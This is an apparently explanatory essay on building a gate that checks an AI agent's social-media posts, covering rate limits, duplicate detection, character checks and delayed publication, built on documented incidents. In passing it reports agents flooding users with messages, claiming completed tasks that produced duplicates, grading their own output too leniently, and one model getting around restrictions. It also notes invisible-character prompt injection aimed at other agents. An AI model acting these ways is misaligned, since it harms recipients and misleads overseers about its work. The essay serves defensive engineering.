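In the user trial, the throttle's queue never held more than five requests. A queue of 100 was therefore strong evidence that something was wrong, and the throttle could react without identifying the worm. The limit only slows a worm down, but because the excess requests are queued, a program can also monitor the queue's length for signs of one.

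This works for posting too. The museum's gate refuses excess posts instead of queuing them, so it can count refusals, which should be rare in normal operation. If the gate raises an alarm at the tenth refusal, a fault that produces 100 posts an hour will trigger it after about eight minutes, when the gate has let only five posts through. The alarm could alert a member of staff, but it is better if it also switches the agent off, since the fault may begin at night.

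If the alarm threshold is *Q* refusals or waiting messages, the time to the alarm is roughly the time the agent takes to use up its burst plus *Q*/(*s* − *r*), where *s* is the rate of attempts and *r* is the permitted rate. The closer *s* is to *r*, the longer the alarm takes, and if *s* is no higher than *r* it never goes off. An agent that misreads the calendar and publishes two false posts an hour will publish 48 in a day without a refusal. The throttle's designers conceded that a slow virus could pass through without delay, but expected other defenses to deal with it because those would have more time.

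Balthrop and colleagues calculate that a limit of one new connection a second would slow Nimda by a factor of 400. An outbreak that took a day would then take more than a year, leaving ample time to repair the vulnerable machines. The museum's limit also gains time, because a fault that would have produced 300 posts in three hours would take just over six days to do so. But somebody still has to use that time to stop the fault, because a false notice that the museum is closed can mislead visitors on the first afternoon.

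### What to do with the excess

A gate can refuse excess messages with an error, drop them silently or delay them. Suppose the museum's agent makes 300 attempts in three hours. The results would be:

| Treatment of the excess | Posts accepted | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse with an error | 11 | The agent receives 289 errors |
| Drop silently | 11 | The agent has no sign that 289 posts failed |
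| Delay without a limit | 11 | 289 posts are still waiting |
| Delay, but stop at 10 waiting | 5 | The gate stops everything after about eight minutes |
| Reject the whole batch | 0 | If the agent submitted all 300 together, none appears |

If a platform returns an error when an agent reaches a rate limit, a well-behaved agent can wait and try again. X does this, with a message that identifies the limit and suggests trying again later. But an agent may instead try to get around the limit, as Claude did with other restrictions. Silently dropping messages gives the agent no reason to look for another route, but it makes the agent's records wrong. For example, if the agent believes it has announced a closure on Thursday, it won't announce it again.

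Delay works well for computer connections, where a request is usually just as useful a second later, but less well for posts. At two an hour, the 289 waiting posts would take another six days to appear, long after someone had fixed the fault, and any correct post would have to wait behind them. A notice that the museum closes in an hour would be false by the time it appeared. Such a queue needs a maximum length and an expiry time for each post.

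Like the throttle's last step, GitHub's rejection of a whole batch blocks even the part that would have been allowed. This gives the strongest protection against a runaway agent, but it is harsh on a museum that announces six events on the day it publishes its spring program. A gate that accepts posts one at a time cannot reject a batch, but it can have a similar effect by suspending the agent after a set number of refusals.

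### Cascades

Balthrop and colleagues suggest using rate limits wherever an attack or a cascading failure moves faster than people can respond. AI agents can create a cascade by starting other agents. If each agent starts three more, the fifth round adds 243 agents, bringing the total to 364 including the original. If each has its own copy of the museum's allowance, together they can publish over 19,000 posts in a day. If they all have to go through one gate with one bucket, they can still publish at most 53.

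GitHub limits the branching instead. By default, an agent may assign work to only one other agent in each run, and may launch only one other automated job. After five rounds there would be six agents instead of 364. An operator can raise the cap, and a cap of three would again let the number of new agents triple each round. The default makes growth linear but doesn't stop it, because a chain in which each agent starts one more can continue forever.

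GitHub therefore adds other limits. Comments and issues that agents create through its system do not trigger further automated jobs, so an agent cannot restart itself with its own comment. By default, each agent has 20 minutes to finish, and only one agent job runs at a time for each AI engine. An operator can also set a time after which a workflow no longer runs.

GitHub's built-in delays of five or ten seconds apply only between assignments in the same run. The default cap of one assignment leaves nothing to delay, so the delays matter mostly when an operator has raised the cap. Even then, they slow a cascade only by seconds. Five assignments take about 40 seconds in total.

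A posting agent can enter a cascade without starting any other agent. Suppose the museum's agent also answers comments, and one commenter has an agent that answers replies. Each answer triggers another, and the two can continue all night with messages that differ enough to pass a duplicate check. GitHub's solution works because GitHub knows which comments came from its own automated account, but the museum cannot always tell whether a commenter is a program. The museum's token bucket still limits its side of the exchange to 53 replies a day, and a lower limit on replies to any one account would end the exchange sooner.

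### X's cut of May 2026

In May 2026 X cut the daily limit for unverified accounts from 2,400 posts to 50 original posts and 200 replies. Kumari's *X introduces posting limits for unverified users* dates the change to between 5 and 16 May and notes that the old limit had applied to both verified and unverified accounts. The new limits don't apply to accounts that pay for verification, according to Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day*. The limits on direct messages and follows stayed the same.

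X says on its help page that it has limits to reduce strain on its systems and avoid downtime. The page doesn't mention spam, but Social Media Today described the change as an attempt to combat bots and expected it to make flooding the site too expensive. It expected little effect on ordinary users, since 80% of them never post. Kumari reports complaints from people who reached the cap, some of whom found their posts moved to drafts or flagged as bot activity.

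The change cut the maximum an account can publish in a day by about 90%, and the maximum number of original posts by 98%. For an operator with many accounts, it mainly increases costs. Sending 2,400 replies a day took one account before the change and now takes 12, while publishing 2,400 original posts now takes 48. Whether that deters anyone depends on how the price of an account, or of verification, compares with what the spam earns. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, says that almost all spam on the site is economically motivated, which suggests that costs do matter.

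Nobody appears to have published a count of spam on X before and after the cut, so the cut's effect on spam is unknown. Automated replies continued, and in July, two months later, X removed 42,000 accounts for automating replies with chatbots. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) reports that one spammer had changed method 40 times. By then, the rule against unprompted replies through the API had been in force for five months, so at least some of the removed accounts were probably posting another way, such as through a browser.

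The removals don't show that the cap failed, because there might have been more spam without it. They are also a poor measure of the problem. Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University who studies bots, said in Straight Arrow's *Bots took over the internet* that 42,000 accounts were "a tiny drop in the ocean", because Twitter used to suspend more than that in an average week. An account that sends 150 unwanted replies a day was within the old limit and is within the new one, so the cut would not have affected it.

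## Detecting duplicates

A rate limit counts five copies of one notice the same as five different notices. A duplicate check can distinguish them, but messages can repeat in four ways, and each way needs its own detection method.

| What repeats | Example at the museum | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The gate gets no reply from the platform and sends the post again | Idempotency key |
| The exact text | The agent submits the same closing notice twice | Hash |
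| Most of the text | The agent rewords yesterday's exhibition post | Overlap of word sequences, or embeddings |
| The recipient | The agent writes again to a journalist who did not answer | Record of past contacts |

### Retries after a timeout

A program that sends a request over a network reports a timeout if no reply comes within a limited time. Brandur Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an article for the payments company Stripe, lists three points at which the connection may have failed: before the request arrived, while the server was working on it, or after the work was done but before the reply got back. In the last case, the post is already public, and a retry publishes it a second time.

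An idempotency key prevents this if the platform supports it:

1. The gate creates a unique label for the post and stores it.
2. It sends the post and the label to the platform.
3. The platform publishes the post and stores the label with the result.
4. The reply never arrives, so the gate sends the same post with the same label.
5. The platform finds the label in its records, publishes nothing and returns the stored result.

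*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft internet standard, specifies that a server should return a conflict error if a retry arrives while the original request is still being processed. The server should also reject a request if the client reuses a key with different content. The draft expired in April 2026, but Stripe, PayPal and other payment companies already had their own versions of these keys.

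The museum needs keys on both sides of its gate, because the agent can resubmit a post to the gate and the gate can resend a post to the platform.

The choice of what goes into the key also matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) uses a key computed from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content and the time period. That works if software stores the request and resends it unchanged. But if the language model rewrites the notice, changing even one word would produce a new key, and the platform would treat the retry as a new post. The museum could instead build the key from the calendar entry and the kind of notice, such as "late opening, 12 June, first announcement". A correction would then need its own key, since its content is different.

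### What agents do when no reply comes

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Jiapeng Li of Microsoft (not the Li who studied Moltbook) measured how often agents create duplicates after such failures. The agents used six simulated services, including social media, email and billing, while the test software made chosen requests fail in set ways. A ledger recorded every action that took effect, so the results did not depend on the agents' reports. The study covers nine models and 25,930 runs.

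When a post had gone through but no confirmation came back, the six strongest models posted it again in 0.5% of runs. They usually checked the account before retrying and found the post there. Two weaker models created duplicates in 18% of runs.

Checking for an existing post before retrying doesn't help if the original request is still in transit. The agent finds no post and sends a second request, and then the original arrives. The strongest models created duplicates in 56% of these runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the figure was 74%, because no error prompted the agent to check.

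Li proves that checking for an existing post cannot by itself prevent duplicates when a request arrives late. Suppose an agent always gets its post published within ten minutes, even when the first request is lost. To do that, it must send the post again if it sees a timeout and no post. If the first request instead arrives after 20 minutes, the agent has the same evidence for the first ten minutes, so it sends the post again and the late request publishes a duplicate.

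A known maximum delay would solve this, because the agent could wait that long before checking, but few services document one. Waiting two minutes avoided duplicates in 99% of runs when every late request took 90 seconds, but even waiting an hour left duplicates in 16% of runs when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours.

Keys worked much better than waiting. When Li made every service accept keys, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried a late request with its original key in 432 cases, none of which produced a duplicate. In two other cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both retries produced duplicates. The gate should therefore assign the key itself and ignore any new one the agent supplies.

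These percentages depend on the mix of faults Li chose, so they don't show how often a real account would post something twice. The proof doesn't depend on that mix, and neither does the practical warning that an agent's own report may not reveal a duplicate. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

If a platform doesn't accept idempotency keys, the museum has to choose between risking a duplicate post and risking a missing one. After a timeout, the gate can look for the post on the account. If it isn't there, a closure notice is probably worth sending again, since two copies do less harm than none. A post about the gift shop can wait until staff have checked. When a service gave the agents in Li's study no way to check, they usually asked a human operator. They created duplicates in 13% of those runs, compared with around 30% when they could check and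 trusted what they found.

### Two checks at the same moment

A duplicate check can also fail because two copies of a program run it at once. Suppose two processes at the museum receive the same visitor's question:

1. Process A looks for a record of an answer and finds none.
2. Process B looks and finds none either.
3. A records its answer and sends it.
4. B records its answer and sends it.

Although both checks worked correctly, the visitor still gets two replies. The remedy is to combine checking and recording into one indivisible step, which programmers call atomic. Each process tries to add the question's identifier to the database through an operation that succeeds only if the identifier isn't already there, so only one process can add it.

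The email service Nylas recommends this in *Prevent duplicate and conflicting agent replies*, along with a lock on each conversation so that only one process at a time can write a reply. The lock is useful because a visitor may send two messages in quick succession. They have different identifiers, so both pass the first check, and without a lock two processes could answer the same conversation. Nylas gives a weaker reason, suggesting that two processes can get past the atomic step within the same millisecond, which should not happen if the step really is atomic. In the Nylas example, the lock expires after 30 seconds in case a process crashes, so a language model that takes longer to write its reply would lose the lock while still writing.

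An atomic step based on an identifier cannot catch two posts that are merely similar, because they don't share an identifier. To catch those, the museum's gate should handle one message at a time, comparing it with earlier posts and recording the result before starting on the next. Even at 100 attempts an hour, this causes no noticeable delay.

If the gate crashes between recording a post and sending it, the post may never appear if the gate records first, or may appear twice if it sends first. To handle this, the gate can mark each post as "sending" before the attempt and "sent" afterwards. After a restart, it must treat any post still marked "sending" as it would a timeout.

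### Identical text

To detect exact copies, the gate can store a hash of each message, which is a short value computed from the text. Identical texts always have the same hash, and the gate can look one up quickly however long its history is. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the hash, so the gate should remove trivial differences, such as extra spaces, before computing it.

This simple check is well suited to repetition like that of Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot. Microsoft had taken Tay offline in March 2016 after it posted racist and abusive messages. When it came back on 30 March, it began repeating the sentence "You are too fast, please take a rest". Meyer (2016) reports in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* that it did so several times a second and filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft made the account private and said it had activated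 Tay by accident during testing.

Tay probably got into the loop by replying to itself. International Business Times reported that Tay put its own account name at the start of each message, so every reply triggered another. Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* speculated that the repeated sentence was an automatic response to people who wrote too often. If so, a message meant to slow other users down caused the flood. Reports disagree on how many tweets were involved. Business Insider put the repetitions at dozens and probably hundreds, but also wrote that thousands of tweets were being deleted.

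A hash check that ignored account names could have stopped the chatbot's repeated message after the first copy. The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016) reports that the message went to hundreds of profiles, and a different name at the start of each copy would have given each a different hash. But a strict check would also have blocked legitimate uses of the message, since the chatbot may need to tell more than one person that they are writing too fast. An operator can allow a standard reply once per recipient and cap its total uses. Ignoring messages from the agent's own account, as Nylas advises, would have prevented the loop from starting.

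Exact copies are common on Moltbook too. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, hashed every post and comment from the site's first three and a half days and found that 34.1% were exact duplicates. The most frequent text appeared 2,623 times. A duplicate check on a single account would miss copies posted by other accounts, so only the platform could have caught all of these.

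Holtz also compared the words in sampled pairs of the remaining messages and found that only 0.20% of pairs had more than half their words in common. Holtz concludes that agents copied texts verbatim and seldom adapted them, but the figure doesn't show that near-duplicates were rare. About 85,000 messages remained, so each had, on average, about 170 others that resembled it this closely. A few large groups of similar messages may account for most of these matches, and very short messages can match by chance.

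### Nearly identical text

A common way to measure overlap between two messages is to list every sequence of three consecutive words in each. The Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct sequences that appear in both messages, divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 if the two sets of sequences are identical and 0 if they share none.

The post "The museum opens late this Friday until nine" has eight words and therefore six three-word sequences, from "the museum opens" to "Friday until nine". If the last word becomes "ten", only the last sequence changes. The two posts then share five of their seven distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.71.

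Some programs use sequences of three characters instead, which gives very different results. The table compares three new posts with the original, ignoring capitalization and counting spaces as characters.

| New post | Three-word similarity | Three-character similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opens late this Friday until ten | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| The museum opens late next Friday until nine | 0.33 | 0.75 |
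| On Friday you can visit us until 9 pm | 0 | 0.17 |

The first new post might be a correction. If the museum does close at ten, visitors need that post more than any other the agent writes that day, but a filter with a threshold of 0.4 blocks it. The same filter allows the third post, which only repeats the original in different words.

The position of a change also affects the score. Replacing "this" with "next" alters three of the word sequences, while replacing the last word alters one, so the three-word filter would allow a correction to the date but block one to the closing time. The filter would block nearly every correction to a longer post. For example, changing one word in the middle of a 40-word post with no repeated sequences leaves a similarity of about 0.85.

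Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because a correction can resemble the original more closely than any rewording does. The museum can instead treat corrections as a separate type of request. The agent names the post it is correcting, and the gate checks that a date, time, price or place has changed. If the original is still in the hold, the correction replaces it. If the original is already public, the gate posts the correction as a reply. Allowing only one correction per post keeps a faulty agent from publishing endless versions this way. A second correction can go to a member of staff.

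Notices that the museum repeats on purpose need an exception too. A weekly reminder that the museum closes on Mondays scores 1 against last week's. Staff can list such notices in advance and set how often each may appear.

ABT's *Building in Public* (2026) describes an agent that kept repeating itself because its duplicate check covered published material but not items awaiting approval. With the museum's 30-minute hold, the same mistake would let the agent submit one notice five times, its full burst limit, before the first copy appeared.

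At 12 posts a day, 60 days of history is 720 posts, and a computer can compare a new post with all of them almost instantly. A platform with 1.3 million posts has about 845 billion pairs to compare, so it needs a shortcut such as MinHash. A hash function gives each three-word sequence an effectively random number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each post. In the example with "nine" and "ten", each of the seven distinct sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two posts keep the same number only if the smallest belongs to one of the five sequences they share, so the chance of a match is 5/7, which is exactly their similarity. The share of matches across 128 hash functions therefore estimates the similarity, typically to within about 0.04. The program can then group posts whose numbers match and compare only those. SimHash, another shortcut, combines the sequences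 into a single fingerprint, often of 64 bits, that differs in only a few bits between similar texts.

Neither shortcut helps with paraphrases, because both measure the same kind of overlap. Embeddings can help. A language model turns each message into a list of numbers, called a vector, and messages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. An embedding could match "until nine" with "until 9 pm", but it would probably also rate "until nine" and "until ten" as very close, so the correction still needs a separate way past the duplicate check.

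Thresholds for embeddings are just as uncertain. The developer reneza runs an agent that flags bug reports as possible duplicates when their cosine similarity is at least 0.85. At first the agent automatically closed reports when its confidence was above 0.95, but it still made mistakes, and reneza now has a person decide. A wrongly blocked museum post is easier to miss than a wrongly closed bug report, because nobody outside the museum knows the post existed. The gate should therefore notify staff of every post it blocks for similarity.

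### One operator's settings

In August 2026 an operator called Rulestack published the settings for an agent that posts and replies to strangers every day without a person reviewing each message. *Rate limits are not quality gates* describes how the system compares every queued post with the last 60 days of sent messages, using sequences of three. The system rejects the whole batch if any post has a Jaccard similarity above 0.4. Rulestack's unrelated posts score under 0.1 against each other, which the operator considers a wide margin.

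With that margin, the filter should rarely block an unrelated post. Rulestack gives no figures for how many rewordings the filter catches or how many corrections it blocks by mistake. It also doesn't specify whether the sequences are words or characters. At a threshold of 0.4, the museum's post about next Friday would pass a filter based on words but fail one based on characters. Another operator would have to test the threshold on its own posts before using it.

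Rulestack also found repetition that the similarity score misses. Its agent tended to use the same polite template on every stranger in different words, such as agreeing first and ending with a question. The system now checks how the replies in a batch begin and end and how much their lengths vary, and it rejects a batch that is too uniform. A separate copy of the model also scores each message. Rulestack added this reviewer because a model tends to overlook its own habits. The last time the agent scored a batch itself, it passed all nine replies, but an independent review found that six opened in the same way.

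This is a practitioner's account of their own system, with no outside test. The template problem is still plausible, and it is hard for recipients to detect because each stranger receives only one reply and has no others to compare it with.

### The same person again

None of these text comparisons would stop an agent from sending one person many completely different messages. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (February 2026) described how Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave an OpenClaw agent access to iMessage. According to Boyd, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts.

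A contact record lists whom the agent has written to, when, and whether they replied. Under Rulestack's rule, the agent may reply to a stranger once, and if that person doesn't respond, it never approaches them again. A negative response also ends the exchange. The system checks the record when it plans a message and again when it sends one. The museum would need a looser rule for visitors who ask questions, since they expect an answer each time. It could apply Rulestack's rule to journalists and other people who have not written first.

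All agents under one operator should use the same record. Tekofsky reports that different staff members at Heifer International rejected the two AI Village agents. A separate record for each agent would not have shown the overlap, and a shared record that listed only individual addresses might not have either. Recording the organization as well would show it, but checking by organization would block far too many messages to a large university or a public email provider. A request to stop, like the one from Guido van Rossum, should apply to every agent and never expire.

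For ongoing conversations, Nylas suggests a limit of three messages in five minutes, after which the system alerts a person instead of sending more. This catches a fast loop, but if the agent can resume after five minutes, it can still send 36 messages an hour in each conversation. Two conversations would reach 500 messages in about seven hours. A conversation that reaches the limit should therefore stay closed until a person reopens it.

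## Checking characters and format

A format check examines each message by itself, without comparing it to earlier ones as a duplicate check does. It can confirm that the text has a valid encoding, fits the platform's length limit, uses only letters from the expected scripts (writing systems such as Latin or Thai), and contains no more than a set number of links and mentions of other accounts. None of this requires a language model, so the same message always gets the same result.

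Passwords and keys are harder to rule out. The gate can search a message for every secret on its list and for the fixed prefixes that some services put on their keys, but it cannot recognize an unlisted password that looks like an ordinary word. Suppose the museum's calendar notes include the staff wifi password, "sunflowers", and the agent copies it into a post. Listing the word would prevent that but would also block every post about Van Gogh's paintings of sunflowers. Even a listed key can get through if a line break splits it, so a message that passes the check may still contain a secret.

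### How long is a message?

The text "Café 👩‍🎨" ends with an emoji of an artist. A reader sees six characters, including the space. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number called a code point, has no single code point for this emoji. It combines a woman, an invisible joining character and a palette. The length of the text therefore depends on what a program counts:

| What the program counts | Length |
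|---|---|
| Visible characters | 6 |
| Characters under X's rules | 7 |
| Code points | 8 |
| 16-bit units (UTF-16) | 10 |
| Bytes (UTF-8) | 17 |

X counts an emoji as two characters and a link as 23, whatever the link's actual length. Bluesky limits posts to 300 visible characters and 3,000 bytes. GitHub rejects comments longer than 65,536 characters. Its checks run in JavaScript, which normally counts 16-bit units, so the example would probably count as 10 there.

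The gate must measure a post's length the same way the platform does. If the gate counts visible characters and the platform counts bytes, a post can pass the gate and then fail at publication, after the hold. The count must also include any text that software adds later. For example, GitHub appends a footer of about 200 to 500 characters to each comment, which counts toward the limit.

GitHub also allows at most 10 mentions and 50 links in a comment. It checks these limits when the agent submits the request, and the error message gives the limit, the actual count and advice on fixing the problem. The agent can then shorten the comment and try again. The posting job repeats the check in case something has altered the recorded request. The specification uses error code E007 both for too many mentions and for errors from GitHub's own interface, so a program that retries after interface errors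 could keep resubmitting a comment that will never pass.

### Look-alike, reversed and invisible characters

Letters from different scripts can look the same. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of "paypal" with a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin "a". A gate can catch this by checking whether a word mixes scripts. That check misses "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic letters, and "Circ1e" with the digit one in place of the "l", because it treats digits as belonging to every script.

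The companion standard describes a stronger comparison, in which the program separates accents from letters, drops invisible characters and replaces each remaining character with a fixed representative of its look-alike group. If two strings produce the same result, they look alike. This works only with a known string to compare against. The consortium warns that a program that only checks whether a word has a look-alike in another script will flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words.

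An easier way to check links is to list the sites the museum's posts may link to. The gate then rejects a look-alike address because it isn't on the list, without having to detect the resemblance.

Some invisible characters control the direction of text, since Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left. One forces the text after it to run right to left. If it comes before the number in "Room 12", the screen shows "Room 21", but a program still reads 12. As UnicodeFYI explains, a reviewer can see a harmless string while the underlying bytes contain something else, which would also affect staff checking the museum's queue. An account that posts only in English doesn't need these characters, so its gate can reject them all.

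Other invisible characters are harder to ban because some legitimate text needs them. Without its joining character, the woman artist emoji appears as a woman next to a palette. The Unicode Consortium also gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with an invisible character in the middle and "names of" without it.

Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed a narrower rule. Software should display an invisible character as a missing symbol, typically an empty box, if it appears where it cannot serve its purpose, for example when one joining character directly follows another. They warn that misplaced invisible characters can hide information from users and help attackers with prompt injection. A gate could use the same criteria to reject messages. This matters for a public account because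 other people's agents read its posts, and an instruction in invisible characters could reach them without any human noticing.

### Normalizing before comparing

The "é" in "Café" can be one code point or two (a plain "e" and a combining accent). The two versions look identical, but the second makes the example 9 code points and 18 bytes long. It also produces a different hash, so a check for exact duplicates would treat a repeated post as new. Normalization solves this by converting both versions to the same form. NFC, the usual choice for publication, generally uses the single code point.

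A stronger form, NFKC, also merges characters that differ in appearance or typographic detail. It would match "ljeto", the Croatian word for summer, whether "lj" is written as one code point or two. But it would also turn "1½ hours" into "11/2 hours". The gate should therefore apply NFKC only to a comparison copy and publish the NFC version.

The gate should fill in any template, then normalize the message, then measure its length. In a 2014 draft of an older security report, the Unicode Consortium notes that joining two normalized pieces of text can produce text that isn't normalized, and that normalizing can lengthen text. In one extreme case, NFKC turns a single code point into 18. These two points still hold, although the Consortium warns in its *Stabilized Technical Report* notice that nobody has maintained the report since 2014 and that newer standards supersede parts of it.

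### Rejecting or repairing a message

When a message fails a check, the gate can reject it or repair it. A silent repair can change the meaning or corrupt the text. If the gate shortens "The museum is closed on Friday until noon" to fit a limit, it may publish "The museum is closed on Friday". If it cuts "Café" after four bytes, it splits the "é" and leaves invalid text.

Deleting characters can also undo an earlier check. In the older report's example, a filter for the word "delete" lets "deXlete" through, where X stands for an invalid character. A later program drops the X, which creates the forbidden word. The report recommends stopping with an error or substituting a visible replacement character. Deleting the forbidden word can fail similarly, because removing "delete" from "dedeletelete" leaves "delete". The gate has to run its checks again after any repair.

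GitHub's specification repairs text in five steps:

1. Remove null bytes, which some programs treat as the end of the text.
2. Check links. If the operator has listed the allowed sites, replace any other address with a notice that it was unauthorized.
3. Do the same for images.
4. In some fields, remove HTML tags that can run code or embed outside content, along with attributes that trigger code. Keep harmless formatting tags.
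5. Leave code samples as they are, and never run them.

The notice in step 2 is better than a silent deletion because readers can see that something is missing, and GitHub logs the address. It would still be a poor result for the museum, since a post inviting people to book tickets is useless without the link.

GitHub keeps no copy of the original text, to make the cleaning harder to get around. The museum could store the original and cleaned versions where the agent cannot read them, so that staff can see what the gate changed.

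GitHub's definition of cleaning includes removing "credential patterns", but none of the five steps does so. The steps also exempt code samples, where a key is most likely to appear. An operator using this design should add a separate search for secrets that includes code samples.

The museum's gate could limit its repairs to changes that no reader would notice, such as converting text to NFC or removing trailing spaces, and reject any post that needs other changes. A rejected notice about an early closing may never appear, so the agent should receive an error that explains the problem, and staff should get an alert if its second attempt also fails. Rejected messages don't use up the rate limit, so without a count of failures the agent could keep resubmitting a bad post all night.

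### Thai characters in English answers

Stray characters can appear without an attacker. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a configuration error that the company introduced on some Claude servers on 25 August 2025. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a short piece of text, according to a set of probabilities. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely have appeared, so some people who asked a question in English may have seen Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

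The error affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. It has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

A script check at the museum could have stopped a post like this at once. The check should reject the post instead of deleting the Thai word, because that word may have replaced one the sentence needs. If it had replaced "not" in "We are not open on Friday", deleting it would leave "We are open on Friday".

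The check would have caught only part of the problem. The same error caused syntax mistakes in code and could presumably have put a wrong English word or number into a post. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline in quality that users reported from this and two other faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A single Thai character in an English post is therefore also a reason to review the agent's other recent posts, even those that passed the check.

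The simplest script rule allows only Latin letters. It would block a Japanese artist's name in Japanese, a quotation in Greek and a welcome message in Ukrainian. A rule that allows only the basic English character set would even block "Café". The Unicode Consortium intends its script restrictions for identifiers, such as usernames and web addresses, and notes that they don't affect which characters people can use in ordinary text.

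The museum could instead require each word to stick to one script, or allow other scripts only in words that appear in the calendar entry for the event. The three rules give different results:

| Text in the post | Latin only | One script per word | Other scripts only from the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stray Thai word | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |
| "paypal" with a Cyrillic letter | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
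| "scope" in all-Cyrillic letters | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |
| A Japanese artist's name from the calendar | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| The agent's own Ukrainian translation | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |

The calendar rule suits the museum best, since it blocks the stray word and the look-alikes but allows the artist's name. The translation needs an exception, so staff could approve certain languages for whole posts, and the agent would have to state the language when it submits a post. The rule would still block a Thai word in an English post.

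### The earthquake of 1925

On 21 June 2017 the Los Angeles Times reported that a magnitude 6.8 earthquake had struck near Santa Barbara, although nobody had felt one. LAist's *L.A. Times' 'Quakebot' Erroneously Reports Massive Earthquake From 1925* explains that the newspaper's program, Quakebot, inserts data from US Geological Survey (USGS) alerts into a prewritten template. According to Claims Journal (2017), researchers at the California Institute of Technology had been revising the location of an earthquake that killed 13 people in 1925. USGS software treated the revision as a current event and emailed an alert.

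Every character in the story was valid, and a script or length check would have found nothing wrong, but the earthquake was dated eight years in the future. iMediaEthics quotes the newspaper's explanation that the email system had changed the year from 1925 to 2025. The BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded* reports that the future date kept all but a few news organizations from acting on the alert.

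A plausibility rule tests whether a value makes sense for the kind of event. For an earthquake report, the rule could require a time within the past hour, which would reject future times as well as old ones. Quakebot's report of a 1925 earthquake gave the date as 2025, so a rule that rejected only old events would have let it through.

Of the mechanical checks on a single message, only a date test could have stopped this story. A program that compared the email with the USGS website would also have found the discrepancy, because the earthquake never appeared there. An editor could have noticed the year, too. A newspaper spokesperson told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews each Quakebot post before publication, yet the newspaper described the tweet it deleted as automated. Either the tweet bypassed the editor or the editor missed the date. The USGS has since added a step in which a person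 confirms automatic alerts.

The museum needs different limits, because most of its announcements concern the future. Its gate also needs dates it can read reliably, which is difficult if a post says "next Friday". The agent can submit the event and date as separate fields, and the gate can write the date into the post itself. Useful rules would then include:

- A post may describe an exhibition as open only between the opening and closing dates in the calendar.
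- The day of the week must match the date.
- The closing time must be later than the opening time.
- A ticket price must fall within the range the museum charges.

The first rule would stop the faulty agent from announcing next year's exhibition as if it were already open, but only if the gate reads the calendar directly instead of relying on the agent's version of it. A plausible error, such as listing an eight o'clock talk at seven, still passes if the calendar doesn't include that detail. An error in the calendar itself also passes, because the gate would compare the post with the same wrong date the agent used.

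## Delayed publication and the cancel window

A post that repeats an error in the museum's calendar can pass every earlier check. The gate holds the post for 30 minutes before publishing it, so that a person or a monitoring program can cancel it.

### The states of a queued post

Every post the gate accepts is in one of four states:

| State | Meaning | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The 30 minutes are running | Someone cancels the post, or the gate releases it |
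| Cancelled | Someone withdrew the post, or it failed the second check | Nothing, unless the agent submits a new post |
| Released | The gate has started sending the post to the platform | The platform confirms it, or the sending fails |
| Published | The platform has confirmed that the post is public | Staff can only delete or correct it |

The released state usually lasts less than a second. If the connection fails during that time, the post stays in that state until the gate has handled the failure like any other timeout.

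The gate should also keep cancelled posts on record and include them in the duplicate check. Otherwise the agent could resubmit a cancelled post and the check would have nothing to compare it with. A cancellation shouldn't return the post's token, because a faulty agent could use it for another faulty post.

### If nobody responds

Three other arrangements look similar to a hold but have different results when nobody acts:

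| Arrangement | Purpose | Result if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Leaves time to object | The post appears after 30 minutes |
| Approval | Requires a person's consent | The post never appears |
| Scheduling | Picks a convenient time for readers | The post appears at that time |
| Deletion | Removes a published post | The post stays public |

Scheduling a post often leaves time to withdraw it too, but not always, because an agent could schedule it for one minute from now. The gate should therefore publish at the scheduled time or at the end of the hold, whichever is later.

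Cancelling a held post means that no visitor ever sees it, which deletion cannot achieve.

### The output commit problem

Engineers of distributed systems, which run across several computers, have long dealt with actions they cannot reverse. Such a system regularly saves its state, and after a crash it returns to the last saved state and repeats the lost work. That works for data inside the system, but if a cash machine has just paid out banknotes, returning to an earlier state erases the record of the payment without bringing back the money. The usual solution to this problem, called the output commit problem, is to withhold the output until the system has saved enough information to reconstruct the state that produced it.

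With agents, mistakes are a concern as well as crashes. Software can restore an agent's files and memory to an earlier state, but it cannot undo an email that the recipient has already read.

In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed letting an agent act first and having a person check the result afterwards. They argue that people often find a result easier to judge than the code that would produce it. GoEx therefore tries to pair each action with one that reverses it, such as deleting a Slack message the agent has just sent. It first checks a list of known reversals. If it finds none, it has a language model write one and records whether that reversal worked, so that the same mistake should happen only once.

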